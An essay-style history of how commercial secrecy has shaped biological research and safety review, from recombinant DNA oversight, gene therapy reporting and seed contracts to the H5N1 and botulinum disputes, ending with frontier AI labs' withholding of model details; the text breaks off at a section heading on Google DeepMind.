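If much of the harm comes from having to ask an owner, public repositories ought to reduce it. Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied one kind, called biological resource centers. Scientists may be more likely to deposit good materials, and papers about good materials attract more citations wherever the materials are kept, so Furman and Stern compared citations before and after access changed. The mouse study built on their approach. Murray and colleagues report that Furman and Stern found a significant positive effect on later research. Stern also co-authored the mouse and patent studies, so the results support one another less than results from unrelated teams would.

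A repository works less well when its users think they may be sued, as happened with Oncomice. The Jackson Laboratory's director announced in 1992 that the laboratory would distribute them without a licence, in defiance of DuPont, but many universities feared a lawsuit and held back, especially from applied research. The 1999 agreement therefore mostly removed a legal risk from mice that were already in stock, and citations rose by 27%. Cre-lox mice had not been available from any open repository before the 1998 agreement, which brought both a simple licence and a supplier. Citations to those mice rose by 47%, though the sample included only 28 of them, so the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

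By the time of the 2013 survey, life scientists were sending more requests to repositories than to one another. But repositories can distribute only what someone is willing or obliged to deposit. Celera's data and DuPont's mice would not have reached researchers through repositories without a public body that could sequence the genes again or bargain with DuPont.

### Company scientists who published more

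Lynne Zucker and Michael Darby studied the most productive biologists of the early biotechnology years, whom they called star scientists. They found that those with ties to companies often published more than their colleagues and that other scientists cited them more. The Boston surveys had also found that professors with industry funding published more papers. This evidence suggests that scientists could work with a company and still contribute heavily to the open literature.

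In Cohen and Walsh's summary, the scientists who founded companies were largely those who already led their fields. Publishing kept up the reputation that had made them leaders, so it could serve both their commercial and academic ambitions. Zucker and Darby also argued that much of what these star scientists knew was tacit, meaning skill learned at the bench that is hard to write down. Readers could not copy this skill from a paper, so a star could publish freely and still have something to build a company on.

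But if the stars were exceptional before any company approached them, their long publication lists do not show that commerce made them more open. Murray and Stern found something similar on a small scale, when the early citation lead of patented articles mostly disappeared after they controlled for the number of authors, whether any were in the United States, and whether any worked in the public sector.

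Cohen and Walsh add that a start-up needs an advantage over its rivals, and that its founders may withhold more than tacit skill. Neither citations to a star's papers nor the Boston group's counts of papers can show what scientists left out of their publications.

The evidence on star scientists counts against the idea that scientists with company ties stop publishing. The studies of mice and genes measure how later research on a discovery changes when access to it becomes easier or harder. Even a laboratory that publishes a great deal can restrict access to its discoveries.

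### Research and conversations that leave no citation

All of these studies cover results that eventually became public. Each mouse was described in a paper, each article was in print before its patent, and Celera's genes were open within about two years. A result that a company keeps as a trade secret would not appear in these samples. If Boots had succeeded in stopping the Synthroid paper, there would have been no citations to count. The losses of 10% to 30% therefore apply to discoveries that other scientists knew existed. Permanent secrecy may reduce later research more per discovery, since nobody can ask for a material they have never heard of, but no one can estimate that effect from citations.

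Research inside companies is also nearly invisible in publication and citation records. In the mouse study, 97.5% of the citing papers had at least one author at a public institution. This sample suits a study of academic access, but a firm that used a mouse for years and published nothing would not appear in it.

Citations also cannot show whether people talked less. The conversation that led Mertz to abandon her SV40 experiment did not produce a paper that could be cited. If she had kept quiet about the experiment, the published record would not have shown that anyone had missed a chance to warn her.

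## Trade secrets and the review of recombinant DNA safety, 1976–1984

By 1976 a biologist planning an experiment like Mertz's had to satisfy formal safety rules as well as worried colleagues. NIH guidelines issued that June assigned each kind of recombinant DNA experiment a level of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one. They also required biological containment, the use of bacteria and plasmids unlikely to survive or spread outside the laboratory. The RAC advised the NIH on which plasmids were safe enough, and each university had its own biosafety committee.

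The guidelines bound scientists who took NIH money, but a company that took none could ignore them. In November 1976 two environmental groups petitioned the government to extend the rules to everyone, arguing that an experiment was no less hazardous when a company did it. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA over the next few years, but none became law. The RAC voted to make compliance compulsory for industry, but in 1980 the NIH set up a voluntary compliance scheme instead.

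Some companies had already held back, though no law required them to. Johnson, who directed research at the drug company Eli Lilly, later wrote that his organisation had stopped recombinant DNA work until after the Asilomar conference.

### The insulin gene at UCSF

The best-documented failure to inform safety overseers in these years happened at a university that had to follow the guidelines. In early 1977 UCSF and Harvard were racing to clone the insulin gene in bacteria. The Institute of Medicine's *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) also gives a key role to a team at the City of Hope National Medical Center.

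The UCSF team wanted to use pBR322, a new plasmid from Boyer's laboratory that was easier to work with than the older ones. The RAC approved it provisionally in January 1977, but nobody could use it until the NIH director certified it. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, the scientists lost sight of this distinction. Boyer heard about the approval in Miami and telephoned a colleague in his laboratory, who telephoned Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher who had been in the United States for only six months. Ullrich then began the experiment.

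On 4 February Ullrich and others learned at a laboratory meeting that the NIH had not certified the plasmid. They made no new clones after that but kept growing and examining the ones they had. On 2 March Ullrich confirmed that he had the rat insulin gene, the first gene anyone had cloned from a mammal.

Much of what happened next emerged only in a patent lawsuit between the University of California and Lilly. In December 1995 a federal district court reconstructed the events, partly from the notes of Howard Goodman, one of the two laboratory directors. Goodman contacted Lilly on 9 March and met with Genentech on 12 March to discuss what he might get in return for the clone. When someone at Lilly asked which plasmid he had used, he would not say. On 15 March he wrote in his note of a call to Genentech: "Problem that in Boyer plasmid. Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

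William Rutter, the other director, called the NIH's deputy director for science, DeWitt Stetten, between 16 and 19 March. Rutter testified that he handled the conversation so as "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". If the notes and dates are right, a company that might profit from the gene heard about the problem before the NIH did.

Neither director told UCSF's biosafety committee. Its chairman, David Martin, the microbiologist who complained that capitalism had tainted relations in the laboratory, heard a rumour from a technician in May. He raised the matter at a meeting on 3 June, but the committee learned too little to realise that anyone had broken a rule.

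Ullrich said he destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. By the scientists' account, they then repeated the work with another plasmid, which the NIH certified on 18 April. They submitted a paper to *Science* only three weeks later and announced the result at a press conference on 23 May, without mentioning the breach. The court found that they had kept DNA from the forbidden experiment and used data from it in the paper. The main witness on this point, Walter Gilbert, had led the rival Harvard team and was testifying for Lilly. But Ullrich and the university's own expert agreed that one of the matches between the two sets of data was very unlikely to be a coincidence.

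Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, exposed the breach on 30 September 1977. The head of the NIH's recombinant DNA office apparently first heard of it when Wade telephoned him three weeks earlier, although Stetten had known since March. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists in the field were asking how the California group had finished so quickly under the rules. Everett Mendelsohn, a Harvard historian of science, told the newspaper that preventing a similar breach at Harvard depended entirely on scientists regulating themselves.

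That November, Rutter told a Senate subcommittee that commercial interests had not driven the use of the plasmid. The court concluded that he had not been candid and that commercial interests had driven the team's continued use of the results. The team probably also kept silent because it was racing to be first and because Congress was considering strict new laws. Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach that spring might have led to tighter and less flexible regulation. If so, legislators lacked important evidence when they were deciding whether to trust scientists to police themselves.

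The experiment seems to have been safe. Tests available by May 1977 showed that pBR322 was safer than the plasmid the team switched to, and the NIH certified pBR322 in July. In 1997 an appeals court reversed the district court's ruling that the team's conduct made the patent unenforceable, finding that the choice of plasmid would not have changed the patent examiner's decision. It still accepted that the team appeared to have used pBR322. If the plasmid had been dangerous, the university's biosafety committee might still have had no information beyond a technician's rumour.

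Scientists could also obstruct a safety review for purely academic reasons. In 1979 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked a university committee to approve an early trial of gene therapy. The committee wanted outside experts to read the plan, but Cline resisted because he did not want competitors to learn his ideas. The committee eventually let him reject direct competitors as reviewers. All four experts it consulted judged the experiment premature. In July 1980, before the committee had decided, Cline treated two patients in Israel and Italy. He had told both that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he did. The NIH heard rumours, and the *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October.

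### Two memoranda on confidentiality

Lilly's general patent counsel, A. R. Whale, set out the commercial case for confidentiality while Congress was debating the bills. His *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute* (1977) is dated 27 May, the day the University of California applied for its patent on the insulin gene.

Several of the bills would have required companies to describe their experiments to a government agency before starting them. A competitor could then request the description under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). If the agency released it before the work began, the one-year limit on applying for an American patent could pass before the company had anything to patent, and the company could immediately lose the chance of a patent in many other countries. The release would also show competitors how the company planned to develop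 the product.

FOIA had an exemption for trade secrets, but Whale considered it unreliable. The exemption allowed agencies to withhold trade secrets but did not require them to, and an appeals court had already refused to enforce one agency's promise of confidentiality. Officials also had only ten days to decide each request. Whale cited a former head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who said about 90% of the requests the agency received were industrial espionage. University scientists had even less protection, because a court had ruled in 1974 that a noncommercial scientist's research design was not a trade secret.

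Whale wanted Congress to list the kinds of information that agencies had to keep confidential. He accepted that companies would have to inform the agency and that concern for public health and safety could override the protection, but he did not explain who would decide when.

His proposal dealt with the release of records to the public, but he also feared leaks from federal advisory committees, their consultants, and members of local safety committees who did not work for the company. A ban on releasing records would not fully prevent these leaks, since a scientist who knew enough to judge a company's method might well be working on a competing one.

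Whale, in describing FOIA as a tool for industrial spies, also left out its use in checking on safety. The Environmental Defense Fund, one of the groups behind the 1976 petition, used a FOIA request to discover that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for experiments by Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who had helped to write the guidelines. The NIH put his grants for recombinant DNA work on hold for five months. Investigators found that his laboratory had followed the safety rules and that Harvard, Thomas and the NIH shared the blame for the missing paperwork. The request had exposed a gap in the NIH's records, but it had also considerably harmed a scientist who had done nothing dangerous. An outside group could not check a company's submissions in the same way if they were exempt from FOIA.

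Norman Latker, patent counsel at the NIH's parent department, the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, made a related argument about meetings. In August 1977 the department asked for comments on when its advisory committees should meet in private. It generally favoured open meetings, but asked whether people would submit enough detail to be useful if a committee might disclose it in public.

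Latker (1977), in *Federal Register Notice of August 15, 1977*, replied that it was very difficult to tell at the design stage which parts of an experiment would prove valuable. He supported a clause in one of the recombinant DNA bills that would have exempted every research hypothesis, design and protocol from disclosure. He also argued that the owner of information was in the best position to decide what was proprietary.

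The owner probably knows best what a competitor would pay for, but a protocol that contains a valuable method may also reveal a hazard that the owner has reasons to keep quiet about. Latker was mainly concerned with scientists who submitted their plans to the department for funding, and he wanted the department to distinguish meetings about those plans from other advisory meetings. His memorandum therefore offers only limited support for closing a safety review.

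### Company proposals and closed sessions

Because the bills failed, companies had no legal duty to submit their plans, but they also did not get the stronger protection that Whale wanted. The voluntary scheme relied on the FOIA exemption he had criticised and on a law that made it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without authority. A company could mark the parts of a submission that it considered confidential. Before formally submitting anything, it could also ask the NIH to decide whether the agency would have to release those parts. The guidelines printed in the Federal Register (1994) still had a section on voluntary compliance. Wright, who believed that commerce had changed biologists' norms, called the arrangement "quasi-regulation".

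The government made a similar concession when it offered faster processing of recombinant DNA patents. The faster processing could save up to six months, according to *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*. Applicants who were doing recombinant DNA research had to certify that they followed the NIH guidelines, except for any parts that would make them lose proprietary or patent rights. A company could presumably certify this without describing its experiments to the NIH.

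Companies most needed the RAC's approval for large-scale production. The guidelines limited cultures of recombinant bacteria to 10 litres unless the NIH granted an exemption, far too little to manufacture a drug for the general public. Johnson recalled that Lilly had started work on human insulin before any federal guidelines for large-scale production existed. Critics wanted the NIH to grant no exemptions until it had studied what would happen if large quantities of the bacteria entered drains and sewers. To judge a request, the committee needed information about the organism and the equipment that would contain it, which competitors also wanted.

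The RAC handled proposals to change its rules much more publicly. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explains that, under the 1978 guidelines, such a proposal had to appear in the Federal Register at least 30 days before the committee met. Members then discussed the proposal and any public comments in open session. The NIH also added 14 members in December 1978, including six who were not biologists. When a company's proposal contained proprietary information, the standard procedure was a closed session. The new members could still raise concerns there, but an outside microbiologist or a neighbour of the factory could not respond to details that only the committee had seen. Outsiders also cannot easily establish what members asked about a company's equipment, or who was dissatisfied with the answers.

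A dispute in February 1984 shows that some members were uncomfortable with this procedure. The biotechnology company AGS wanted to release bacteria that it hoped would protect crops from frost. Steven Lindow of the University of California, Berkeley, had planned a similar experiment, but a lawsuit by Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against genetic engineering, was holding it up. The RAC announced a closed session on the AGS proposal. Budiansky (1984), in *Watch on human experiments*, reports that several unnamed members then asked for as much of the discussion as possible to be open.

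Rifkin sued again. He argued that the RAC lacked sufficient grounds to close any of the discussion, and that it had not given the required 30 days' notice of its later decision to open part of it. A federal appeals court ordered the committee not to discuss the proposal until it had given proper notice and explained why any part should be closed. The judges acted on technicalities and did not decide whether a company's trade secrets could justify a closed session.

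At the same meeting, the RAC debated a contentious proposal in public. Researchers at a military medical school wanted to use P2 containment, two levels below the P4 that the RAC had originally required, to clone the gene for a toxin that causes dysentery. Rifkin protested that the work could lead to biological weapons, while supporters said it was vital for developing a vaccine. The RAC approved the change by 9 votes to 5, with 4 abstentions. Budiansky notes that the official the committee reported to generally did not accept recommendations when the vote was this divided. Outsiders could see the arguments and the extent of the disagreement, which would have been much harder in a closed session.

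That week, staff of Representative Albert Gore's subcommittee released a report in which they questioned whether the RAC had the expertise or administrative capacity to handle many proposals from industry. Their doubts were about capacity, but confidentiality makes limited expertise a bigger problem, because in a closed session the committee has to find any mistake itself or bring in a consultant, the kind of person Whale worried about. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture still strongly supported the RAC's role, and the Environmental Protection Agency supported it at least until the agency could issue its own rules.

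### Whether confidentiality bought cooperation

Defenders of closed sessions could point out that AGS did not have to submit its proposal. If the RAC had insisted on discussing every detail in public, a company with a valuable process might not have told the committee its plans. A confidential review by scientists and lay members is surely better than no review.

Companies did submit proposals to the RAC under the voluntary scheme, which gives this argument some support. Their cooperation also counts partly against Whale's prediction that reliance on the FOIA exemption would not "inspire full disclosure", since Congress never passed the protection he wanted. But a company could leave an awkward result out of its submission, and the RAC had little means of finding out.

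Companies had other reasons to cooperate. Some states and cities had passed their own rules, and a company that refused any review would have strengthened the case for a federal law. A company that hoped to sell a drug would eventually need FDA approval, and a record of following the NIH guidelines could help it get that approval. Nobody knows how many companies would have declined to take part if the RAC had met entirely in public.

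The argument supports confidentiality better than it supports voluntary compliance. Congress could have required companies to submit their plans and required the government to protect their trade secrets. Whale himself listed existing laws that protected confidential information this way, including those on workplace safety and consumer products. Under a similar law for recombinant DNA, companies would have had less power to bargain over what they revealed. The RAC's vote for compulsory rules suggests that most of its members did not think cooperation depended on leaving companies free to refuse.

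### The absence of a major accident

Nobody has reported a major accident from the recombinant DNA work of these years, and Cook-Deegan concludes that the feared biohazards "have not proven substantial". This is good evidence that the work was much less dangerous than some scientists had feared in 1974, but much weaker evidence about the quality of the review.

Suppose that companies and universities carried out 1,000 projects, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident if nobody reviewed it. The chance of having no accidents would be

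0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90, or 90%.

If a good review halved the risk of each project, the chance of a clean record would rise only to about 95%. A clean record is therefore almost as likely with no review as with a good one. If each unreviewed project had carried a 1 in 100 risk, 1,000 of them would almost certainly have caused an accident. The record can therefore rule out very dangerous work combined with useless review, but when the risk is low, it cannot show whether a committee was careful or lucky.

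A better test is whether reviewers had the information they needed when they made their decisions, and the biosafety committee at UCSF lacked that information.

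## Withheld safety data and withheld dangerous results in later biology

During the 1990s much of the RAC's work moved from bacteria in laboratories to patients in gene therapy trials. Gene therapy treats disease by putting genes into a person's cells, usually carried by a disabled virus called a vector. More than 4,000 patients had taken part by February 2000, according to *Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D* (Patterson, 2000), Senate testimony by the director of the NIH office that oversaw the trials. Some companies and investigators claimed that their reports of what had gone wrong in these trials were trade secrets.

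### Adverse events and the death of Jesse Gelsinger

An adverse event is any unfavourable change in a trial patient's health, whether or not the treatment caused it. It counts as serious if, for example, the patient dies, nearly dies, is hospitalised or suffers a lasting disability. Many gene therapy patients had advanced cancer, so serious events were common and usually came from the disease. In one lung cancer trial described in the minutes of the RAC (2000), 38 of 48 patients died, and reviewers eventually concluded that the treatment had caused none of the deaths. Reviewers can therefore learn little from a single report and need to compare many trials to find a pattern.

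Two agencies collected these reports, under different rules:

| | NIH, before 2001 | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to report | The investigator | The sponsor, often a company |
| Events to report promptly | All serious events | Serious events that were unexpected and possibly due to the treatment |
| Deadline | "Immediately" | 7 days if fatal or life-threatening, otherwise 15 |
| Public access | Open discussion by the RAC | Confidential, with narrow exceptions |
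| Main sanction | Loss of NIH funds | Halting the trial |

The NIH's rules covered trials at any institution that received its money for recombinant DNA research, which in practice meant most of them.

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Tucson, Arizona, whose liver could not properly break down ammonia. Diet and pills controlled the condition, and he volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. In September 1999, researchers gave him a corrective gene carried by an adenovirus, a type of virus that causes colds. He died four days later, apparently because his immune system attacked the virus and his organs then failed.

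Overseers already knew about the general hazard. Thompson (2000), in *Human Gene Therapy*, recounts that some RAC members objected in December 1995 that delivering the virus directly to the liver was dangerous, but the committee approved the trial after a vigorous public discussion. The investigators reported Gelsinger's death immediately. The NIH then alerted everyone running gene therapy trials and asked those who used adenoviruses for their safety data.

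But the FDA found that the university had failed to report promptly that two patients had suffered serious side effects. When seeking volunteers' consent, the researchers had also not told them that monkeys had died after a similar treatment. Gelsinger's ammonia level should have kept him out of the trial. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company that helped fund the institute. The FDA's findings, as Thompson describes them, don't show whether his commercial interest in the field influenced what the team reported.

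### How many events reached the NIH

Writers often state that only 39 of 691 serious events in similar trials had reached the NIH on time. The 39 comes from subtracting 652 from 691. California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*, a digest of press reports, gave a total of 691 events, 652 of which the NIH had never seen before. *Gene Therapy*, from the office of Representative Henry Waxman, who was investigating the trials, lists a January 2000 letter in which he asked the NIH for copies of the 652 reports.

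The NIH soon raised the total from 691 to 970, according to California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS*, and the RAC's minutes confirm the higher figure. LeRoy Walters, a former RAC chairman, told the FDA's magazine that investigators had reported only 35 to 37 of the 970 as required. That is under 4%, compared with 5.6% for the familiar figure of 39 of 691. In testimony, Patterson acknowledged that many investigators had been under-reporting but gave no count. The official evidence therefore supports the complaint of under-reporting and suggests that reporting was slightly worse than the familiar figure indicates.

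The 970 events came from more than 70 trials with over 1,200 participants, and most were not warnings about gene therapy. Investigators classed 85 of them as unexpected and possibly associated with the treatment, and only one, Gelsinger's death, as definitely associated. Under the FDA's narrower rule, fewer than 90 would have needed a prompt report. It is unclear how many of those were among the few dozen the NIH received. Still, a committee looking for patterns cannot assume that reports it has not seen are harmless.

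Trade secrecy probably accounts for only part of the gap. In 1999 investigators sent the NIH 103 reports on their own initiative. By early March 2000, after the scandal, it had received 464 that year. Many investigators could evidently report when they knew someone was checking. Walters told a Senate hearing that researchers did not take the RAC seriously because it had lost its power to approve trials, California Healthline reports. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) had proposed removing that power, and all 11 industry comments on the point supported the change. Patterson replied to Walters that the loss of approval power did not affect anyone's duty to report.

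BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999) describes one investigator who asked NIH officials and RAC members to keep a patient's death confidential. Other investigators and sponsors had labelled reports proprietary, which according to the minutes prevented the RAC from reviewing them. The sources mention "several" such reports, far fewer than the hundreds that were never sent. But labelling a report proprietary was more deliberate than forgetting to send one, and better compliance could not settle whether a company was entitled to keep a patient's injury secret.

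### Whether an injury could be a trade secret

The labels prompted a RAC discussion in September 1999. The RAC stated that nobody should designate adverse-event reports as confidential "either in whole or in part" (quoted in a proposed rule, NIH 2000). Investigators could leave out real trade secrets, such as how a company made its vector. In December 2000 the NIH proposed to adopt this policy. Reports of serious events would be open to the public, and the NIH would not accept confidentiality claims for them.

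The Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), the industry's main trade association, objected at length. BIO's *Recombinant DNA Research* explains what a competitor could infer from the reports and from the annual summaries that went with them:

- The rate of adverse events could indicate how many patients had enrolled, and so how far the product had got.
- Combined with results at different doses, the reports might show the largest dose that patients could tolerate.
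- The number of patients who dropped out could point to a flaw in the trial's design, which a competitor could then avoid.
- An unexpected effect might suggest a new use for the product, and publishing it could cost the company a patent on that use.

Most of these firms had no product to sell and lived on investors' money. BIO predicted that investors would stop funding them if rivals could learn so much for free. It also quoted a court brief the NIH itself had filed that January, in which the agency argued that companies would risk developing unproven products only if they could count on confidentiality.

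BIO's legal argument was stronger than its prediction. The FOIA exemption that Whale had thought unreliable in 1977 had become much more useful to companies. In August 1999 a federal appeals court had applied it to FDA files, including adverse-event reports, on four abandoned drugs. BIO argued that the test was whether disclosure would cause a company substantial competitive harm, and that the public's interest in safety could not be weighed against that harm because Congress had already weighed the two when it wrote the exemption. If BIO was right, an NIH official who released the reports could be committing a crime.

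The case for openness was that people outside a trial could use the information. Local review boards had to decide whether to let similar trials continue, and patients whether to join or stay in them. Ruth Macklin, who chaired the RAC's working group on the subject, pointed out that a report from one trial could lead investigators elsewhere to ask their patients for consent again. The FDA could halt a dangerous trial, but it generally could not tell the public why. From December 1999 it passed reports to the NIH every week, but the NIH had to keep those confidential too. NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000) records that, for this reason, most members of a working group that advised the NIH director wanted investigators to keep reporting to the NIH directly.

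The NIH also noted that the RAC had been reviewing safety data in public for more than a decade, and that companies had used its reporting form for years. Hundreds of trials had started under those conditions, which weakens BIO's warning that disclosure would end research. It does less to answer the complaint about competitors, because so few of the reports had arrived.

BIO also objected that the public might misread raw reports. A case that the RAC discussed in March 2000 gives this objection some support. A patient in Arkansas with advanced melanoma developed a severe buildup of fluid in the abdomen 15 days after a dose of gene therapy, and later died. The investigator thought the treatment was possibly to blame. After learning of the case, the biosafety committee at the University of South Florida suspended its own trials of the same product and asked for more information. More than 300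 patients had received the product without anyone reporting this complication, and the company said that its safety review had found no problem.

The suspension was the kind of response disclosure was meant to allow. A committee responsible for other patients heard of a possible danger and stopped to ask about it, as Pollack had done when he heard about Mertz's experiment. But the suspension also meant a delay for dying patients who had few other options, and one could call it an overreaction to a single ambiguous report.

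Several RAC members and most of the director's working group shared the worry about raw data. The working group's majority wanted experts to analyse the reports before anyone presented them in public. A few members of the group wanted the NIH to publish every report immediately with the patients' names removed, and others wanted the NIH to stop receiving reports altogether.

### The rule of 2001

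The NIH received 38 comments on its proposal, most of them favourable. Two trade associations, four companies and two patient groups opposed it. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (2001), the final rule, replaced the blanket statement that reports were not confidential with a case-by-case procedure. A company could label information a trade secret, and the NIH would consider the company's account of competitive harm and decide whether the label was justified. If it was, the NIH could not publish the information without the owner's consent, but would ask for consent when publication would help people understand an important safety issue.

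The NIH also adopted the FDA's narrower definition of the events that had to be reported promptly. A new safety board would review the reports in closed session, as the RAC had once reviewed companies' proposals, and then describe the general patterns in public.

BIO had suggested something similar, though it wanted only government employees to see the raw data. The companies won much of the argument about publication, while the NIH kept its direct access. The NIH also did not leave the decision to the owner, as Latker had recommended in 1977. The arrangement seems adequate for finding a side effect that recurs across many trials, if investigators send their reports. It does less for a patient or an outside scientist who doubts the board's judgement. A company can still refuse to release a finding that is both valuable to competitors and alarming to patients, and data on the highest tolerable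 dose could easily be both.

### Seed contracts and independent research on crops

Gene therapy companies had to generate safety data and show them to someone, but a dispute over genetically engineered crops concerned experiments that outside scientists could not do.

In February 2009, 26 university entomologists who studied the insect pests of corn complained to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about restrictions on their research. Anyone who bought engineered seed had to sign an agreement that prohibited research without the company's permission. Scientists could plant ordinary corn in a test plot without asking, but for engineered corn the company might want a say over the study's design or publication. The entomologists wrote that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions". One such question was how quickly insects were becoming resistant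 to the toxins that the crops produced. The EPA relied on outside scientists for advice on this, so the restrictions also limited what the regulator could learn. The entomologists did not make their names public, because they depended on the same companies for seed and permission.

The companies replied that they had to protect their intellectual property and make sure people grew the crops as regulators required. Monsanto, the largest of them, said it already had general agreements allowing many universities to do research on its commercial seed. Later in 2009, after talks with some of the entomologists, the American Seed Trade Association adopted principles that let public scientists study seed already on the market more freely. Companies kept control over varieties they had not yet released, although those are the ones regulators still have to decide on.

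Emily Waltz described such a case in *Nature Biotechnology* that year. Scientists working at the request of the seed company Pioneer had found that an experimental corn seemed to kill ladybirds, which eat crop pests, and the company did not let them publish. The EPA later approved a Pioneer corn with the same toxins, after the company submitted studies that found no such harm. The unpublished result may have been wrong, as first results often are. Other scientists would normally check by repeating the experiment, but the contract stopped them.

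The complaint shows that a seed company could prevent inconvenient results by deciding who was allowed to study its crops, without hiding anything it already knew. It is not evidence that any crop on sale was dangerous. DuPont's terms for engineered mice had a similar effect, but in the seed case some of the missing research concerned the risks of the owner's own product.

### The H5N1 influenza papers

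In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin wanted to publish research on H5N1 bird flu, and met resistance from people worried about safety. H5N1 rarely infects people but has killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Both laboratories had made altered versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. The NIH had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

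The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that could help someone repeat the work to cause harm. The recommendation was not binding, but the journals were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

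Nobody managed to set up the private channel. Someone would have had to decide which of the world's influenza laboratories could be trusted, and officials also had to consider export controls and freedom of information laws. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Part of the case for publication was that countries where H5N1 was circulating had supplied samples of the virus, and their laboratories might use the findings to recognise a dangerous change in the wild virus.

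The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts and additional information. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died, which many people had not understood from the first reports. The Dutch government required him to obtain an export licence before he sent the manuscript to *Science*, and he did so under protest. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June 2012.

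Board member Michael Osterholm complained that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to produce the outcome they wanted. Others thought the board had overreacted in December. The attempt to contain the information had also come late, after Fouchier had presented his main result at a conference and reviewers had read both manuscripts. But outsiders could see who had recommended what, and the board had to reconsider its first recommendation within four months.

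### The botulinum toxin sequence

In October 2013 a group at the California Department of Public Health, led by Stephen Arnon, reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that bacteria from a sick infant produced what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin. Botulinum toxins cause botulism, a paralysing and sometimes fatal illness, and the group found that the available antitoxins did not work properly against the new one. The group therefore published the discovery without the genetic sequence, which journals normally require authors to deposit in a public database, and said it would withhold the sequence until there was an effective treatment.

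The authors and the journal's editors decided to withhold the sequence after consulting several federal agencies, though no law or government order required them to. They were concerned that someone might use it to make a toxin that doctors could not treat. They also named a condition for releasing the sequence, which a company guarding a trade secret has no reason to do.

The danger turned out to be smaller than it had seemed. In 2015, after the sequence had become public, Susan Maslanka of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and her colleagues reported that an antitoxin already part of the standard treatment completely neutralised the toxin. They also found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types.

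Withholding the sequence probably slowed this correction. A specialist who could have compared the sequence with those of known toxins would have seen that it resembled a type for which doctors already had an antitoxin, and might have suggested the right test within weeks. Instead, other laboratories had to wait for the sequence or a sample of the bacteria, and no independent test appeared in print for more than a year and a half. The delay also had other causes, since US law strictly controls who may handle these bacteria and the strain made a second toxin that complicated the tests. The scientists had withheld the sequence because they believed that existing treatments would fail, and withholding it made that belief harder to check.

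Given what Arnon's group knew in 2013, the decision to withhold the sequence was defensible. If the toxin had been untreatable, a delay of a year or two would have been a minor harm by comparison. It would have been better to send the sequence in confidence to a few independent laboratories at the start, although confidential sharing had proved very hard to organise for the whole field of influenza research.

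### What owners hide and what is dangerous

Companies withhold information that a competitor would pay for or that might frighten investors, customers or regulators. Protective secrecy is meant to prevent harm, so it applies to information that a malicious or careless person could use. A scientist who asks for information and does not get it may be unable to tell whether the secrecy is commercial or protective.

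In these cases, the two kinds of withholding seldom applied to the same result. Early side effects in a gene therapy trial were worth hiding from a rival, but they would not have helped anyone make a weapon, and patients needed to know about them. The same was true of results on ladybirds and resistant insects. By contrast, the H5N1 and botulinum findings came from publicly funded or government laboratories with no product to protect. A company that sold antitoxins might even have wanted to publicise a new toxin. Fouchier and Kawaoka also had an academic incentive to publish, because they stood to gain priority for a striking result.

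The two kinds of secrecy can overlap. A company that develops a hazardous method might keep it secret because it is valuable, which would also keep it from people who would misuse it. That protection would last only until the company decided that a patent, which requires disclosing the method, was worth more than the secret.

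## The closing of publication at frontier AI laboratories, set against biology's record

Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, often have both a product to protect and a dangerous result, whereas in the biological cases these usually belonged to different organisations. The companies compete for customers and investors, and their models may also help people commit crimes or build weapons. OpenAI has given both competition and safety as reasons for a single decision to withhold information.

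### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI, founded in 2015, promised to encourage its researchers to publish their code and to share any patents with the world, according to Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026). It released its first language model, GPT-1, along with the code and the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights can run, test and modify the model, which makes weights the closest thing in AI to the biologist's plasmid.

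OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-2 in 2019. It said it feared that people would use powerful language models for influence campaigns, so it released a smaller, weaker version first and the full model later that year. Arnon's group similarly held back the botulinum sequence temporarily for a stated protective purpose.

From GPT-3 in 2020 onward, OpenAI kept the weights of its main models and its training procedures secret, and much of the industry did the same. Björkegren notes that some observers saw a commercial motive, because the secrecy began just as the models were becoming economically useful. But as the models became more capable, they also became more useful to criminals, so the timing also fits a desire to prevent misuse.

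OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave test results but left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. The model's size would interest a rival planning its own model, but it is hard to see how it would help someone misuse GPT-4. OpenAI could answer that helping others develop powerful models faster is itself dangerous. By that argument, though, every fact worth hiding from a competitor is also a safety risk, so an outsider cannot tell which reason led OpenAI to withhold the details.

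### Google DeepMind's embargo
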